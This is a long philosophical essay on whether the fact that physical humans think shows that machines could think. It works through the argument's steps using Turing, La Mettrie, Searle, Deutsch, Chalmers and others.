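# Can human thought be reproduced in a machine? The argument that thinking humans show thinking machines are possible

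## What the argument says and what each step needs

The argument starts from the premises that humans think and that they are physical things, with nothing supernatural in them. It concludes that physical things can think, and that people could build other physical things that do. Parts of this reasoning are about two hundred years older than the electronic computer, and it appears to require no knowledge of how brains work.

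A reader of AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer questions from the public, gave one version of the argument in *Why are people so skeptical about the notion that a sufficiently advanced …*. The reader reasoned that if humans are intelligent because of the way their brains are built, a computer could replicate that structure or, failing that, a powerful enough simulator could run a whole human body atom by atom. Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher and co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, gave a shorter version in a 2025 speech at the University of Toronto. "The brain is a biological computer," he said, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*, and he asked why a digital computer should not do the same things. In a longer extract in Shimabukuro (2025), Sutskever gives this as his reason for being sure that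 AI will one day do everything people can do.

Another version of the argument starts from the fact that people make thinking beings when they have children. In *Are Thinking Machines Possible?*, Sebastien Markley presents a dialogue in which two students plan a science fair project. One of them, Siegfried, observes that women have created human beings throughout history and proposes to do the same with metal and plastic. But when Alan Turing asked in 1950 whether machines can think, he excluded people born in the usual way from what he counted as machines.

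Written out with its hidden stages, the argument runs as follows.

1. Humans think.
2. Humans are wholly physical: nothing non-physical does any part of human thinking (the physical premise).
3. So some wholly physical things think.
4. So a thinking thing could be made on purpose (the making step).
5. So a thinking thing could be made wholly or partly of non-living parts, including a digital computer (the materials step).
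6. So people are able to build such a thing (the ability step).

Thinking here covers reasoning, understanding, learning and solving problems. One disputed point is whether it also requires consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the system.

Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2 by logic alone, and anyone who accepts it must give up the idea that matter cannot think. Humans are an existence proof, an actual case that shows something is possible without showing how to make it. But lines 1 to 3 contain nothing about deliberate making, non-living parts or human skill, so each later line needs its own premise.

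### The premises that the short version leaves out

The making step is missing the premise that whether a thing thinks depends on its present physical make-up and not on how it came to exist. Many properties do depend on a thing's origin. A banknote copied atom for atom would still be a forgery, because a genuine note has to come from the right printer. If thinking depended on origin in the same way, a perfect copy of a person might not think.

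Siegfried argues against this possibility by imagining a copy of his friend Roy, with the same posture and temperature and with every atom in the brain at the same position and velocity. Someone who denied that the copy was conscious would have to allow that people could walk about with ordinary religious and philosophical opinions while experiencing nothing. Siegfried grants that this is logically possible but considers it absurd. A better reason for siding with him is that a person's past seems able to affect present thinking only through the traces it has left in the body, and the copy has the same traces. Some of the copy's memories would be false, and some philosophers hold that what a thought is about depends on past dealings with the world, but the copy could start having such dealings at once. This step looks the safest of the three extra steps.

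The materials step is harder. Its premise is that non-living parts can also have whatever makes a brain think. A clock can be made of brass, wood or quartz, since all that matters is that it keeps time. But nobody can bake nourishing bread out of steel, even in the exact shape of a loaf, because nourishment depends on chemistry. Thinking is like the clock according to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of. It is more like the bread according to biological naturalism, on which minds are natural products of brains and depend on causal powers that a program alone does not supply. Lines 1 to 3 are compatible with either view.

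Markley's dialogue contains the usual argument for the clock side. Siegfried imagines replacing one neuron with a tiny synthetic device that holds the same chemicals and affects the neighbouring cells in the same way. He repeats the swap until no natural neuron remains, then asks when consciousness is supposed to have disappeared. Roy objects that metal parts would upset the salt balance of the surrounding fluid. Siegfried answers that this is a thought experiment and that each device need only behave as some neuron might, which seems fair. When Roy adds that science could never measure a brain exactly enough, Siegfried disagrees but moves on to a different argument. The weakness of the replacement argument is in the first swap, where Siegfried assumes that a synthetic part can do everything for a brain that a neuron does, which the materials step leaves open.

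If the machine is a digital computer, two more things must be true. First, the relevant workings of the brain must be computable, which means that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could work them out step by step. Second, the calculation must itself be thinking, even though a calculation of the weather is not rain. Simulating the brain (calculating what it would do) would therefore have to achieve the same result as duplicating it (building a second system with the same causal powers). The AskPhilosophers reader assumes both points in the example of the atom-by-atom simulator. The engineer Dean Wooldridge does too, in a passage that *On the Possibility of Designing a Machine with Mental Capacities* (Wrede, 1998) quotes as part of the case for thinking machines. Wooldridge wrote that, given a purely physical explanation of the brain, "computer-like structures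 are in principle capable of precisely duplicating such performance."

The version of the argument that opens Chris Wrede's essay spells out a premise for the ability step: "we can design any machine made of physical stuff." As worded, this is false, since stars are made of physical stuff and nobody can design and build one. The step requires only that people have, or can get, the knowledge, tools, materials and time to build a machine that thinks as humans do.

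Wrede doubts that people could design a thinking machine, because he argues that a designer would have to understand the whole complexity of the brain and all of physical law, and people probably never will. He adds that successive models of the brain would converge on a biological brain as they improved. But he allows that people might one day make a thinking thing on purpose by constructing DNA to order, since human DNA already contains a working design. So Wrede accepts the making step and drops the materials step. His standard for the ability step is surely too high, since brewers made beer for thousands of years without knowing what yeast was. Still, making a brain may require much more understanding than making beer.

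Rejecting line 2, on the other hand, removes one argument for thinking machines but does not show that they are impossible, because the conclusion could be reached without the physical premise. The AskPhilosophers reader saw this and asked why, if intelligence comes from a soul, machines should not have souls too. The reader thought that only a god who kept souls from machines could prevent it. But souls might attach to living bodies by some regular law, without anyone deciding that they should, and a person who doesn't believe in souls can still reject the materials step.

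### Logically, physically, technically, soon

Every line after the third uses the word "could", explicitly or implicitly, and the word has at least four senses. Jack Copeland draws part of the distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, where he separates machines that obey the physical laws of the actual world from machines that one can merely describe. One of his examples is an accelerating Turing machine, which performs each operation in half the time of the one before. If its first operation takes one moment, it completes infinitely many within two moments. The description contains no contradiction, but it gives no reason to believe that such a machine could exist.

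Here is the conclusion of the bare argument in each of the four senses.

- **Logically:** "The idea of a made thing that thinks contains no contradiction." The argument is more than enough for this, and many people who believe in souls would agree.
- **Physically:** "The laws of nature allow a made thing that thinks." For an exact copy of a person the argument is strong, since it adds only the premise of the making step. For a computer it is only as good as the materials step.
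- **Technically:** "People could acquire the knowledge and tools to make a thing that thinks." The existence of human beings is encouraging here, but so is the existence of stars to someone who wants to build a star.
- **Soon:** "People will make a thing that thinks within ten years." The argument gives this no support, because humans were thinking physical things a thousand years ago, and its premises were as true then as they are now.

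Speakers easily switch between these senses. The AskPhilosophers reader starts with what a sufficiently powerful simulator could do, which is at most a claim about physical possibility. The reader then says that "we can replicate physical structures in machines easily enough", which is a claim about technical ability and is untested for brains. The Decoder reports that Sutskever called the timing uncertain and mentioned three, five or maybe ten years. He may have had good grounds for those numbers, but they would have to come from the record of progress in AI, since no date follows from the fact that brains are physical.

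### What would count as reproducing human thought

Reproducing human thought may mean building a machine that matches the results of thought, one that also matches the processes behind those results, or one that has experience. A pocket calculator gets the same results as a child doing long multiplication, but it uses quite different steps, and nobody supposes that it experiences anything as it works.

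Roy uses the difference between results and processes to argue against Siegfried's proposal that a robot able to answer any question as a human would must be conscious. He imagines thousands of people writing down every question anyone was likely to ask, with a typical human answer to each, and storing them all in a machine. The machine would answer convincingly while doing no more than a jukebox does when it picks out a record. It could not be built in practice, because the number of possible conversations is far too large, but the example still shows that, in principle, good answers do not by themselves reveal what produced them.

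The argument alone supports the three aims unequally. Matching results is the least demanding aim, because the builder may use any method that works. But human beings lose some of their value as an existence proof here. They show that a brain can produce these results, so a builder who uses other methods has to show separately that those methods are good enough. Sutskever's claim that AI will do everything people can do is about results, so it could still be true even if no computer ever worked like a brain.

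The human case is directly relevant if the goal is to match the processes of human thought, but "the same process" is unclear until someone picks a level of description. A machine could reproduce a person's steps of reasoning, the signals between their neurons, or the movements of their atoms. Matching a finer level makes the inference from the human case safer but the machine harder to build.

Experience is the most contested of the three. Many functionalists would say that anything with the right processes has it, and their opponents deny this. Siegfried argues that anyone who refuses to accept human-like answers as a sign of consciousness has no reason to believe that other people are conscious either. This overstates the case, because we also know that other people have the same kind of brain as we do and came about in the same way. A copied human body would have at least the same kind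 of brain, whereas a computer that gave good answers would share neither the brain nor the origin.

### Two meanings of "machine"

People often argue that humans are machines and humans think, so machines can think, and therefore there can be no objection in principle to a thinking computer. This version of the argument is weaker than it sounds, because "machine" first means a system of parts that interact according to physical laws but later means a computer, and no step justifies the change.

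The physicist Sean Carroll openly uses the broad sense of "machine" in Preposterous Universe's *We Are All Machines That Think*. Asked for his thoughts on thinking machines, he replied that the questioner was talking about his friends. A commenter under his post complained that calling people machines in this sense means only that thinking obeys physical laws, and leaves open whether it resembles anything that actual machines do. The commenter is right about the limits of the slogan, and Carroll's own essay supports the point. He notes that programmers separate hardware from software, but evolution does not, and neurons do the work of both. This is a reason to be cautious about moving from "the brain is a machine" to "the brain runs something like a program".

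John Searle, the American philosopher who denied that running a program is enough for thinking, treated the meanings as separate questions in 1980. As quoted in Stablecross' *Searle's Chinese Room Argument*, he asked whether a machine could think, whether a man-made machine could, and whether a digital computer could. He answered the first with an obvious yes, because people are machines that can think.

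Technical vocabulary makes this mistake easier to make. Logicians call a procedure "mechanical" if a person could carry it out by rote with paper and pencil. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out every such procedure. A physical device or a biological organ might have basic operations that no person could perform with paper and pencil, so it remains an open question whether a machine, in the everyday sense, could do something non-mechanical. Copeland points out that the logicians' terminology makes this question sound as if it answers itself.

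Gualtiero Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, examined the same inference in the literature on the mind. The fallacy, which Copeland named, is to suppose that because the mind is a mechanism, the results of Turing and his fellow logician Alonzo Church guarantee that a Turing machine can do what the mind does. Piccinini describes two ways this guarantee could fail even if the brain is entirely physical. The brain might compute functions that no Turing machine can compute, though he sees little reason to believe that it has access to the exotic physics this would require. Or the brain might be a mechanism that doesn't compute at all. Following an exact rule also isn't enough to make something computable. The halting function is exactly defined, giving 1 for each Turing machine that eventually stops and 0 for each that runs forever,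 but no Turing machine can compute it.

None of this is evidence that a computer could not think. Piccinini rejects an inference, leaves the conclusion to experiment, and treats how well a computer can approximate a physical system as a separate question. But his point affects Sutskever's argument, which depends on what "biological computer" means. If it means only an organ that handles information by physical means, then one answer to his question about digital computers is that they may be the wrong kind of device. If it means that the brain carries out computations that a digital computer could also carry out, the question makes sense, but the premise already assumes most of what he wanted to prove. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies a similar assumption in a talk he gave in 2024. In that talk, Sutskever treated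 an artificial neuron as the computational equivalent of a biological one, and inferred that a ten-layer network could do anything a brain can do in a tenth of a second. The post's writer thought this extremely doubtful. It is a claim about materials, and it does not follow from the physical premise.

### Hobbes and La Mettrie

The broad sense of "machine" comes from a time when the most impressive machines were clocks. Thomas Hobbes, in the *Introduction* to *Leviathan* (1651), begins by calling nature the art by which God made the world, and says that people can imitate it. Life, he writes, "is but a motion of Limbs" that starts from some principal part within. He therefore sees no reason to deny that a watch, or any other automaton (a machine that moves itself), has an artificial life. He describes the heart as only a spring, the nerves as strings and the joints as wheels.

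This combines a making step and a materials step, but for life rather than thought. Hobbes defines life so broadly that a watch qualifies. By an "Artificiall Man" he means the State, whose soul is the sovereign power, whose memory is the counsellors, and whose reason and will are equity and the laws. He says that man is both the matter and the maker of this artificial man, so humans do all its thinking. Elsewhere in *Leviathan* he describes reasoning as a kind of reckoning, adding and subtracting the consequences of names, but he does not connect this to the passage about watches in the introduction.

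The French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie argued for the physical premise at length in *Man a Machine* (1748). René Descartes had held that animals are machines but that humans also have a mind made of a separate substance. La Mettrie argued that humans are machines too. His evidence is mostly medical. Fever, opium, coffee, hunger and old age all change how people think and feel, and mind and body fall asleep together. He also argued that animal brains resemble human brains, and that the human brain is the largest relative to its body and the most folded. He concluded that "soul" is an empty word for the part of a person that thinks. He compared the difference between a human and an ape to that between a clock that tracks the planets and an ordinary watch, in that the first has more wheels and springs.

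La Mettrie then came close to making the whole argument. Jacques de Vaucanson had built celebrated automata, including a duck and a flute player, which had taken more skill than the duck. La Mettrie wrote that a talking man would take still more, but should no longer be regarded as impossible, "especially in the hands of another Prometheus." This is a claim about what a maker of genius might manage, so it also bears on the ability step. But the result he describes is speech, and he does not say that the talking man would understand its words.

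La Mettrie had reasons to hold back. He admitted that he connected thought with matter "without being able to see the links", and said he was content not to know how plain matter comes to feel. He also believed that living tissue has its own principle of motion. As evidence he cited muscles that contract after removal from the body, a frog's heart that beats for an hour on a warm table, and polyps that grow into whole animals from pieces. He wrote that this principle alone separates organised matter from the inorganic, and Vaucanson's mechanical duck lacked it. Someone who accepted this could agree that man is a machine and still doubt that any metal machine would think.

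### Who rejects which step

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose accepts that the brain is physical but rejects part of the argument that follows, because he holds that the brain depends on physical processes no Turing machine can compute.

| Step | What someone who rejects it holds | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical premise | Something non-physical does part of human thinking | Descartes and others who hold that mind and matter are separate |
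| Making step | A mind depends on its origin, or human hands cannot create one | Roy, at the start of Markley's dialogue; few philosophers who accept the physical premise |
| Materials step, for any non-living parts | Only a biological brain, or something very close to one, could think | Wrede |
| Materials step, for digital computers only | Running a program is not enough, or brains do something that programs cannot | Searle; Penrose |
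| Ability step | People will not learn enough about the brain to build its equal | Wrede; those who hold that nobody can model the brain |

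## The case from physics and computation

Physics and the theory of computing bear mainly on whether the brain's workings can be computed, and functionalism bears on whether that computation would itself be thinking. If the answer to both questions is yes, the argument's step from brains to other materials holds for ordinary computers, given enough memory and the right program.

### One computer in place of many machines

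In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing allowed only digital computers to take the machine's part. He admitted that this restriction looks drastic, but argued that it excludes much less than it seems to.

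Turing's argument concerns discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another with nothing in between. He described a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless someone stops it with a lever, and a lamp that lights in one of the wheel's three positions. One table gives the next position for each current position and lever setting, and another shows whether the lamp is lit in each position. Anyone who has both tables and knows where the wheel starts and how the lever moves can predict everything the machine will do.

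A digital computer can make the same prediction. It stores the tables, looks up the present state and the input, records the next state and prints the output. With enough storage and speed, it will give the same answers as the original machine. Given different tables, it can imitate a different machine, which is why Turing called digital computers universal. Michael Nielsen (2015), a computer scientist, thinks people take this flexibility for granted, and compares it to a single machine that works as a car, a bicycle and a spaceship.

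In practice, a computer usually works from compact rules rather than a complete table. Turing estimated that the computer at Manchester in 1950 had about 2 to the power of 165,000 possible states, far too many to list. The principle is still the same, so if a discrete-state machine of any design could pass as a person, an ordinary digital computer with enough storage, enough speed and the right program could too.

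### Continuous nerves and discrete steps

Turing wrote later in the same article that "the nervous system is certainly not a discrete-state machine." The strength of a signal reaching a neuron can vary smoothly, and a small error in that strength may make a large difference to the signal the neuron sends on. A digital computer has to round such quantities, so one might expect its imitation of a brain to go wrong.

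Turing replied by describing a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser, then used for some kinds of calculation. Asked for the value of pi, it might type 3.14 on one occasion and 3.15 on another. A digital computer could not predict which answer the analyser would type. But it could give the right sort of answer by choosing at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and an interrogator would then find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart.

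This is a good reply for the analyser because its errors stay small and affect only the last digit, but Turing gave no reason to think that the errors in a simulated brain would also stay small. A calculation with a single neuron helps show when they do.

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is a much simplified model that neuroscientists often use. Its voltage rises as input arrives and leaks back towards a resting level, and when the voltage reaches a threshold the neuron fires. Suppose that it has a time constant of 20 milliseconds, which sets how quickly the voltage responds. A steady input drives it towards 20 millivolts above rest, and the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest. If V is the voltage above rest, V rises at a rate of (20 − V)/20 millivolts per millisecond. For a neuron that starts at rest, this gives

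V(t) = 20(1 − e^(−t/20)).

The neuron fires when V reaches 15. That happens when e^(−t/20) has fallen to one quarter, at t = 20 ln 4, or about 27.7 milliseconds.

A digital computer can get nearly the same answer without solving the equation. It calculates the rate of change, assumes that rate stays constant for a short step, updates the voltage and repeats. With steps of 1 millisecond, each step closes one twentieth of the remaining gap to 20 millivolts. V is 14.99 after 27 steps, just too low, and 15.24 after 28, so the simulated neuron fires at 28 milliseconds. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, it fires on the 277th step, at 27.7 milliseconds. The exact time is an endless decimal that begins 27.7258, and no step size will reproduce it in full, but small enough steps will bring the error below any chosen limit.

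So continuity by itself does not stop a digital computer from approximating this neuron as closely as anyone likes. But the problem Turing described still appears when the input is weaker. An input that drives the same neuron towards 15.1 millivolts makes it fire after about 100 milliseconds, while one that drives it towards 14.9 never makes it fire. A tiny error in measuring the input can therefore determine whether an impulse occurs. In a network, one extra impulse can affect many other neurons, so a simulated brain might soon behave quite differently from the brain it copied.

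This would ruin predictions of what a particular person will say next Tuesday, but it matters much less for building a machine that thinks as people do. Real neurons are noisy too, and people go on thinking when an impulse comes late, so the simulation only has to do something that the brain might have done.

The bigger gap is that the example began with a correct equation. Smaller steps reduce the error in solving an equation, but they don't correct errors in the equation itself. Real neurons have branches, chemical signals and connections that change with experience, and a human brain has tens of billions of these cells. Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith deny that anyone could write adequate equations for a whole brain. Researchers are only beginning to test this in small animals, using simulations based on a connectome (a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections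 between them).

### From procedures to physical systems

The Church-Turing thesis covers only rote procedures, so it does not show that equations describing the brain exist or that a computer could solve them. An argument from computing to brains must also include a claim about physical systems.

In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), David Deutsch, a physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, conjectured that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, including any object on which people could experiment. Later writers call this the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. A simulation is perfect, in his sense, if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish the computer from the object, even statistically. The computer must also work by "finite means", which requires that only a finite part of it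 moves at each step, that the motion depends only on a finite part, and that the rule for the motion can be written down in full.

A paper-and-pencil procedure that no Turing machine could carry out would refute the Church-Turing thesis. Deutsch's physical version of the thesis would be false if any object, such as a brain or a rock, behaved in a way that no computer could reproduce. Deutsch stressed that this makes it a claim about nature, with the same standing as the conservation of energy. Logic alone doesn't rule out a device that could compute the halting function, telling within a fixed time whether any given program will stop. If a physical theory predicted such a device, we could test the prediction by running the same programs on an ordinary computer. If a program stopped after the device had indicated that it would run forever, that would count against the theory.

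In its strict form, the principle fails for a Turing machine in a world of classical physics. Classical quantities vary continuously, so they have more possible values than a Turing machine's finite inputs can represent. The leaky neuron is an example, since a digital computer can only approach its firing time by what Deutsch calls "successive discrete approximation". He therefore described a universal quantum computer and gave a proof that it could perfectly simulate any physical system with a finite-dimensional state space, roughly one with only a finite number of states that measurement could tell apart.

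Deutsch left open whether all finite systems in nature are of this kind, but he cited work on the thermodynamics of black holes as evidence that they are. That work implies that anything inside a surface of limited area has only finitely many distinguishable states.

Although the argument relies on quantum computers, it also applies in principle to the computers people have now. A Turing machine can compute every function of whole numbers that a quantum computer can. An ordinary computer can also calculate the probabilities of a quantum system's behavior, although the amount of computation can grow enormously with the size of the system. This growth would be a serious obstacle if thinking depended on delicate quantum effects throughout the brain. If it doesn't, approximating the brain as a classical system should be enough.

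Some people hold the much stronger view that the universe is a computer. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak discuss this as Zuse's thesis, according to which all familiar physical phenomena are large-scale patterns in a computation running everywhere at the smallest scales. Deutsch's principle doesn't require this, because a computer could simulate a waterfall even if waterfalls compute nothing.

### Deutsch's argument for artificial general intelligence

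In his 2012 Aeon essay *Creative Blocks* (abridged version on the Oxford Martin School website, 2012), Deutsch used the principle to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program with all the cognitive abilities characteristic of people, must be possible. He wrote that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate, "in arbitrarily fine detail", whatever the laws of physics require objects to do. Since brains are physical objects, some program would do whatever a brain does, including understanding why there are infinitely many prime numbers.

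By 2012, Deutsch's claim had changed from perfect simulation to emulation in arbitrarily fine detail, which is easier to achieve and allows approximation of the kind used for the neuron. He had also become more confident. In 1985 he thought it must remain an open question whether the principle holds in nature, but in 2012 he wrote that universality follows from the known laws of physics. He goes further in a sentence that a reader quotes from the full essay in the forum thread *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, saying that universality was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s. His proof covered systems with finite-dimensional state spaces, but it did not establish that every real system has such a state space, so the principle is still a well-supported conjecture rather than a theorem about the actual world. For brains this gap may be small, since no established theory of physics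 gives them powers that computers lack.

Deutsch also responded to John Searle's complaint that people have always compared the mind to the latest technology. Before computers, they compared it to steam engines and telegraph systems, and Searle thought the comparison with a computer program was no more substantial. Deutsch replied that universality, the ability to imitate any other object, is not a metaphor. He is right that computers have this ability and steam engines don't. But this doesn't show that the mind is a program, just as a computer's ability to emulate a steam engine doesn't show that a steam engine is a program.

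Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) agrees that AGI must surely be possible but doubts that universality reaches as far as Deutsch supposed. It argues that many ordinary things have no satisfactory physical description. Almost anything can be a vehicle, and no list of arrangements of atoms would pick out all vehicles or all games, because they are defined partly by purposes and meanings. This is a good objection to defining thinking in terms of atoms. It is less of a problem for emulating one particular brain, since an engineer can simulate a car in detail without defining "vehicle".

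The blogger's other objection is that no algorithm could recognise things. To apply a rule, one must first recognise the things it applies to, and if that required another rule, the process could never start. A commenter answered that the chain of rules could end in something hardwired in the brain, which seems right. A thermostat responds to cold without using a rule to identify it, and a computer's circuits respond to voltages without one too.

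These arguments do not show how to write the program. Deutsch wrote in 2012 that AGI research had made no progress in six decades, and he blamed bad philosophy. In his view, people are distinguished by their ability to create new explanations, by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and nobody knew how to program that. He thought a single idea might be enough, because people have this ability and apes do not, so the information for it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. A reader in the forum thread pointed out the flaw in this argument. Intelligence might need four ingredients, of which chimpanzees have three. The fourth would explain the difference between the species, but a programmer would still need the other three. In his talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch called AGI inevitable but very hard, with no sign that it was imminent.

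### Chalmers's emulation argument

David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave a more explicit argument that relies on some of the same physics. Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, used "AI" to mean artificial intelligence of at least human level. An emulation, in his sense, simulates the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The argument runs:

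1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban, that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to make other intelligent systems. The conclusion follows because Chalmers assumes that people with this capacity will use it unless a defeater prevents them.

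Chalmers supports the first premise with biology. Every organ of the body appears to be a machine in the broad sense, and he sees no reason to treat the brain as an exception. For the second premise, he argues from physics that people can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as they like, and could therefore emulate any machine by simulating its smallest parts. He adds that understanding of biological machines is growing steadily, with seemingly no limit. The third premise is partly a matter of definition. An emulation approximately reproduces patterns of human behaviour, and he counts anything that does so as AI.

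The second premise contains two claims. One is the claim about physics that Deutsch also made, that a computer could emulate a brain. The other is the ability step, that people will become able to do it. In 2012 Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on the article, under the same main title, *The Singularity*. One critic had suggested that brains may be too complex to emulate in the time allowed. Chalmers guessed that simulating cells and their connections very well would take until the end of the century, with another century for the remaining structure of the brain and one more for the body and its surroundings. He called these seat-of-the-pants estimates, not science. He also argued that brute-force emulation could succeed without much theoretical understanding. If so, Wrede was wrong to require a designer who understands the whole brain, although someone would still have to know which of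 its features to copy.

Chalmers lists three ways to resist the argument. The first is to say that the brain is more than a machine, which the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof. The second is to say that people will never be able to emulate the brain. Chalmers puts Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus here because both argued that no computational machine could emulate human thought. The third is to accept that the brain could be emulated but deny that the emulation would have a mind, as Searle and the philosopher Ned Block did.

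He replies to Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus that his argument does not require the artificial system to be a classical computer, or to compute at all. If Penrose is right that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, engineers might build a device that uses them too. Dreyfus denied that the brain works by applying rules to symbols, but accepted that it might work by simpler processes like those in artificial neural networks, which engineers can also build.

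The reply requires a larger concession to Penrose than to Dreyfus. Someone who agrees with Dreyfus about rules and symbols can still accept the whole materials step, because neural networks run on ordinary digital computers. Someone who agrees with Penrose has to give up the digital computer and hope that non-living parts could use the quantum processes in question. On that view, the argument can still support the claim that a machine could think, but it no longer gives a reason to expect a computer program to do so.

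Selmer Bringsjord, a critic of the 2010 article, argued that humans can exceed the limits of Turing machines but AI cannot. Chalmers saw little reason to believe the claim about humans. He replied that if it were true, and humans were natural systems, then nature would contain processes that go beyond Turing machines, and he saw no obvious reason why an artificial system could not use them. Even an ordinary computer, he added, could send out instructions that led to such a system being assembled by physical processes in its surroundings. Other critics said that intelligence depends on having a body and a culture. Chalmers answered that an emulation could include a simulated body and surroundings, though this would require more computing.

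In the 2010 article, he dealt with Searle and Block by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour, since systems with superhuman outputs would transform the world whether or not they had minds. That is reasonable in an article about the effects of AI, but it means the argument is about matching the results of human thought. Someone could accept every premise and still doubt that an emulation thinks. The objection he considered most important was that non-physical processes might affect the brain in ways that nobody could emulate. He found little evidence for this but did not consider the matter entirely settled.

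### Functionalism and multiple realisation

The main philosophical reason to believe that an emulation would really think is functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a pain because of its role. That role consists of what causes the state, how it affects other states and what behaviour it leads to. The belief that it is raining, for example, typically comes from seeing or hearing rain, and together with a wish to stay dry it leads a person to pick up an umbrella. This description doesn't mention neurons, so a functionalist would say that a state with the same role in another system is the same belief.

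Turing's wheel is a very simple model of the idea. Its tables fully describe what being in the second position means for the working of the machine. An engineer could use electrical relays or wooden pegs to build a machine that follows the same tables. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, meaning that different physical arrangements can fill the same role. In the 1960s the American philosopher Hilary Putnam used Turing's machine tables as a model for mental states, and argued that pain was unlikely to be the same physical state in people and in octopuses.

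People attached importance to the fact that computers and nervous systems are both electrical, but Turing had already argued that this similarity was superficial. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a computer he planned in the nineteenth century but never finished, was to work entirely with wheels and cards, and all digital computers are in a sense equivalent. Turing concluded that anyone looking for real similarities should look for "mathematical analogies of function". On this reasoning, a computer doesn't have to resemble a brain in its materials.

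Functionalism combined with universality gives the strongest case for the materials step. If mental states are roles in an organised system, and a computer can reproduce the organisation of any system it can emulate, then an emulated brain would have mental states and would think. Deutsch held a similar view, and wrote that it would be racist to define persons by how much carbon they contain. This is unfair to opponents who think that living chemistry contributes to thinking, because they have a reason to care about chemistry and may be mistaken without being prejudiced.

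Multiple realisation also gives less support here than it first appears to. People and octopuses both have living nerve cells, so similarities between their minds show at most that thinking can occur in very different kinds of living tissue. And functionalism doesn't specify how much detail a role includes. If a neuron's role is only to fire at the right times, a silicon chip could fill it. But if the role includes absorbing and releasing many different chemicals, perhaps only something very like a living cell could fill it, and a functionalist would then have to reject the materials step.

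How the copy is made also matters. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes two routes from a living brain to a non-biological system, which are replacing its parts gradually and scanning it to load the result into a computer. Siegfried, in Markley's dialogue, imagines the first route, in which artificial neurons would act physically on their neighbours. In the scanned copy, the neurons are numbers in a memory, and a functionalist must say that changes in those numbers count as filling the roles. Searle denied this, arguing that a simulation lacks the causal powers of what it simulates.

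Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he thinks that any system in the actual world with the brain's internal computational structure would also have the important inner aspects of a mind, including consciousness. This can be held as a claim about the laws of nature, without accepting that consciousness is nothing more than a functional role. A person who doubts the physical premise can therefore still believe that computers could think, provided that minds accompany the right organisation as reliably in silicon as in nerve tissue.

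## The case from evolution and human reproduction

The arguments from physics and functionalism depend on theories about what brains and computers do. Evolution and human reproduction are more concrete evidence, because both have turned unthinking matter into thinking beings. Advocates of thinking machines have cited both to argue that a mind can be made without a miracle or a full understanding of minds.

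### Chalmers's evolutionary argument

Chalmers set out an argument from evolution alongside his emulation argument, with the same meanings for "AI", "before long" and "defeaters":

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers supported the second premise by comparing evolution with engineering. Natural selection produced human brains without a goal or foresight, by preserving variations that happened to help organisms survive and reproduce. Engineers can choose a goal and abandon a design that isn't working, so Chalmers thought that people should in principle be able to get the same result much faster.

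An opponent might reply that evolution had advantages engineers will never have. Perhaps a superior intelligence or some non-mechanical process helped it, or its history was too complex to repeat, or it was enormously lucky. Chalmers dealt with most of these replies by adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. The second premise is then easier to accept, because it no longer covers cases in which evolution had supernatural help or extraordinary luck. Anyone who suspects such help or luck must reject the first premise instead. Biologists have a great deal of evidence that human brains evolved by ordinary physical processes, but it is much harder to find out whether this took extraordinary luck.

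The new wording doesn't support the materials step. Evolution has only made brains out of living cells, so someone who believes that thought depends on living tissue can accept the first premise and answer that engineers could at most grow another living brain. The argument better supports the making step, because it describes thinking beings arising where there were none, without a mind directing the process. If it works, it also supports the ability step, though the philosopher Daniel Dennett was more cautious about that. In *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds* (1994), he held that the best reason to think robots might one day be conscious is that humans are conscious and are themselves a sort of robot, designed by natural selection. But he allowed that it "may be wildly over-ambitious" to expect human makers to do the same with other materials and methods.

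### The selection effect

Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) considers whether human-level intelligence evolved by luck. It compares two possibilities. In the first, small and easily found improvements lead from the simplest nervous systems to human-level intelligence on most planets with life. In the second, workable designs are so rare that such intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. In both cases, everyone who studies the history of their own planet will find that intelligence evolved there, because the planets where it didn't evolve have nobody to look. Because of this observation selection effect, they can't infer from their own planet's history how likely intelligence was to evolve, just as someone who interviewed only lottery winners couldn't learn the odds of winning.

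Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. If any observers who exist are certain to find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether evolving it is easy or hard, then that finding doesn't favour either hypothesis.

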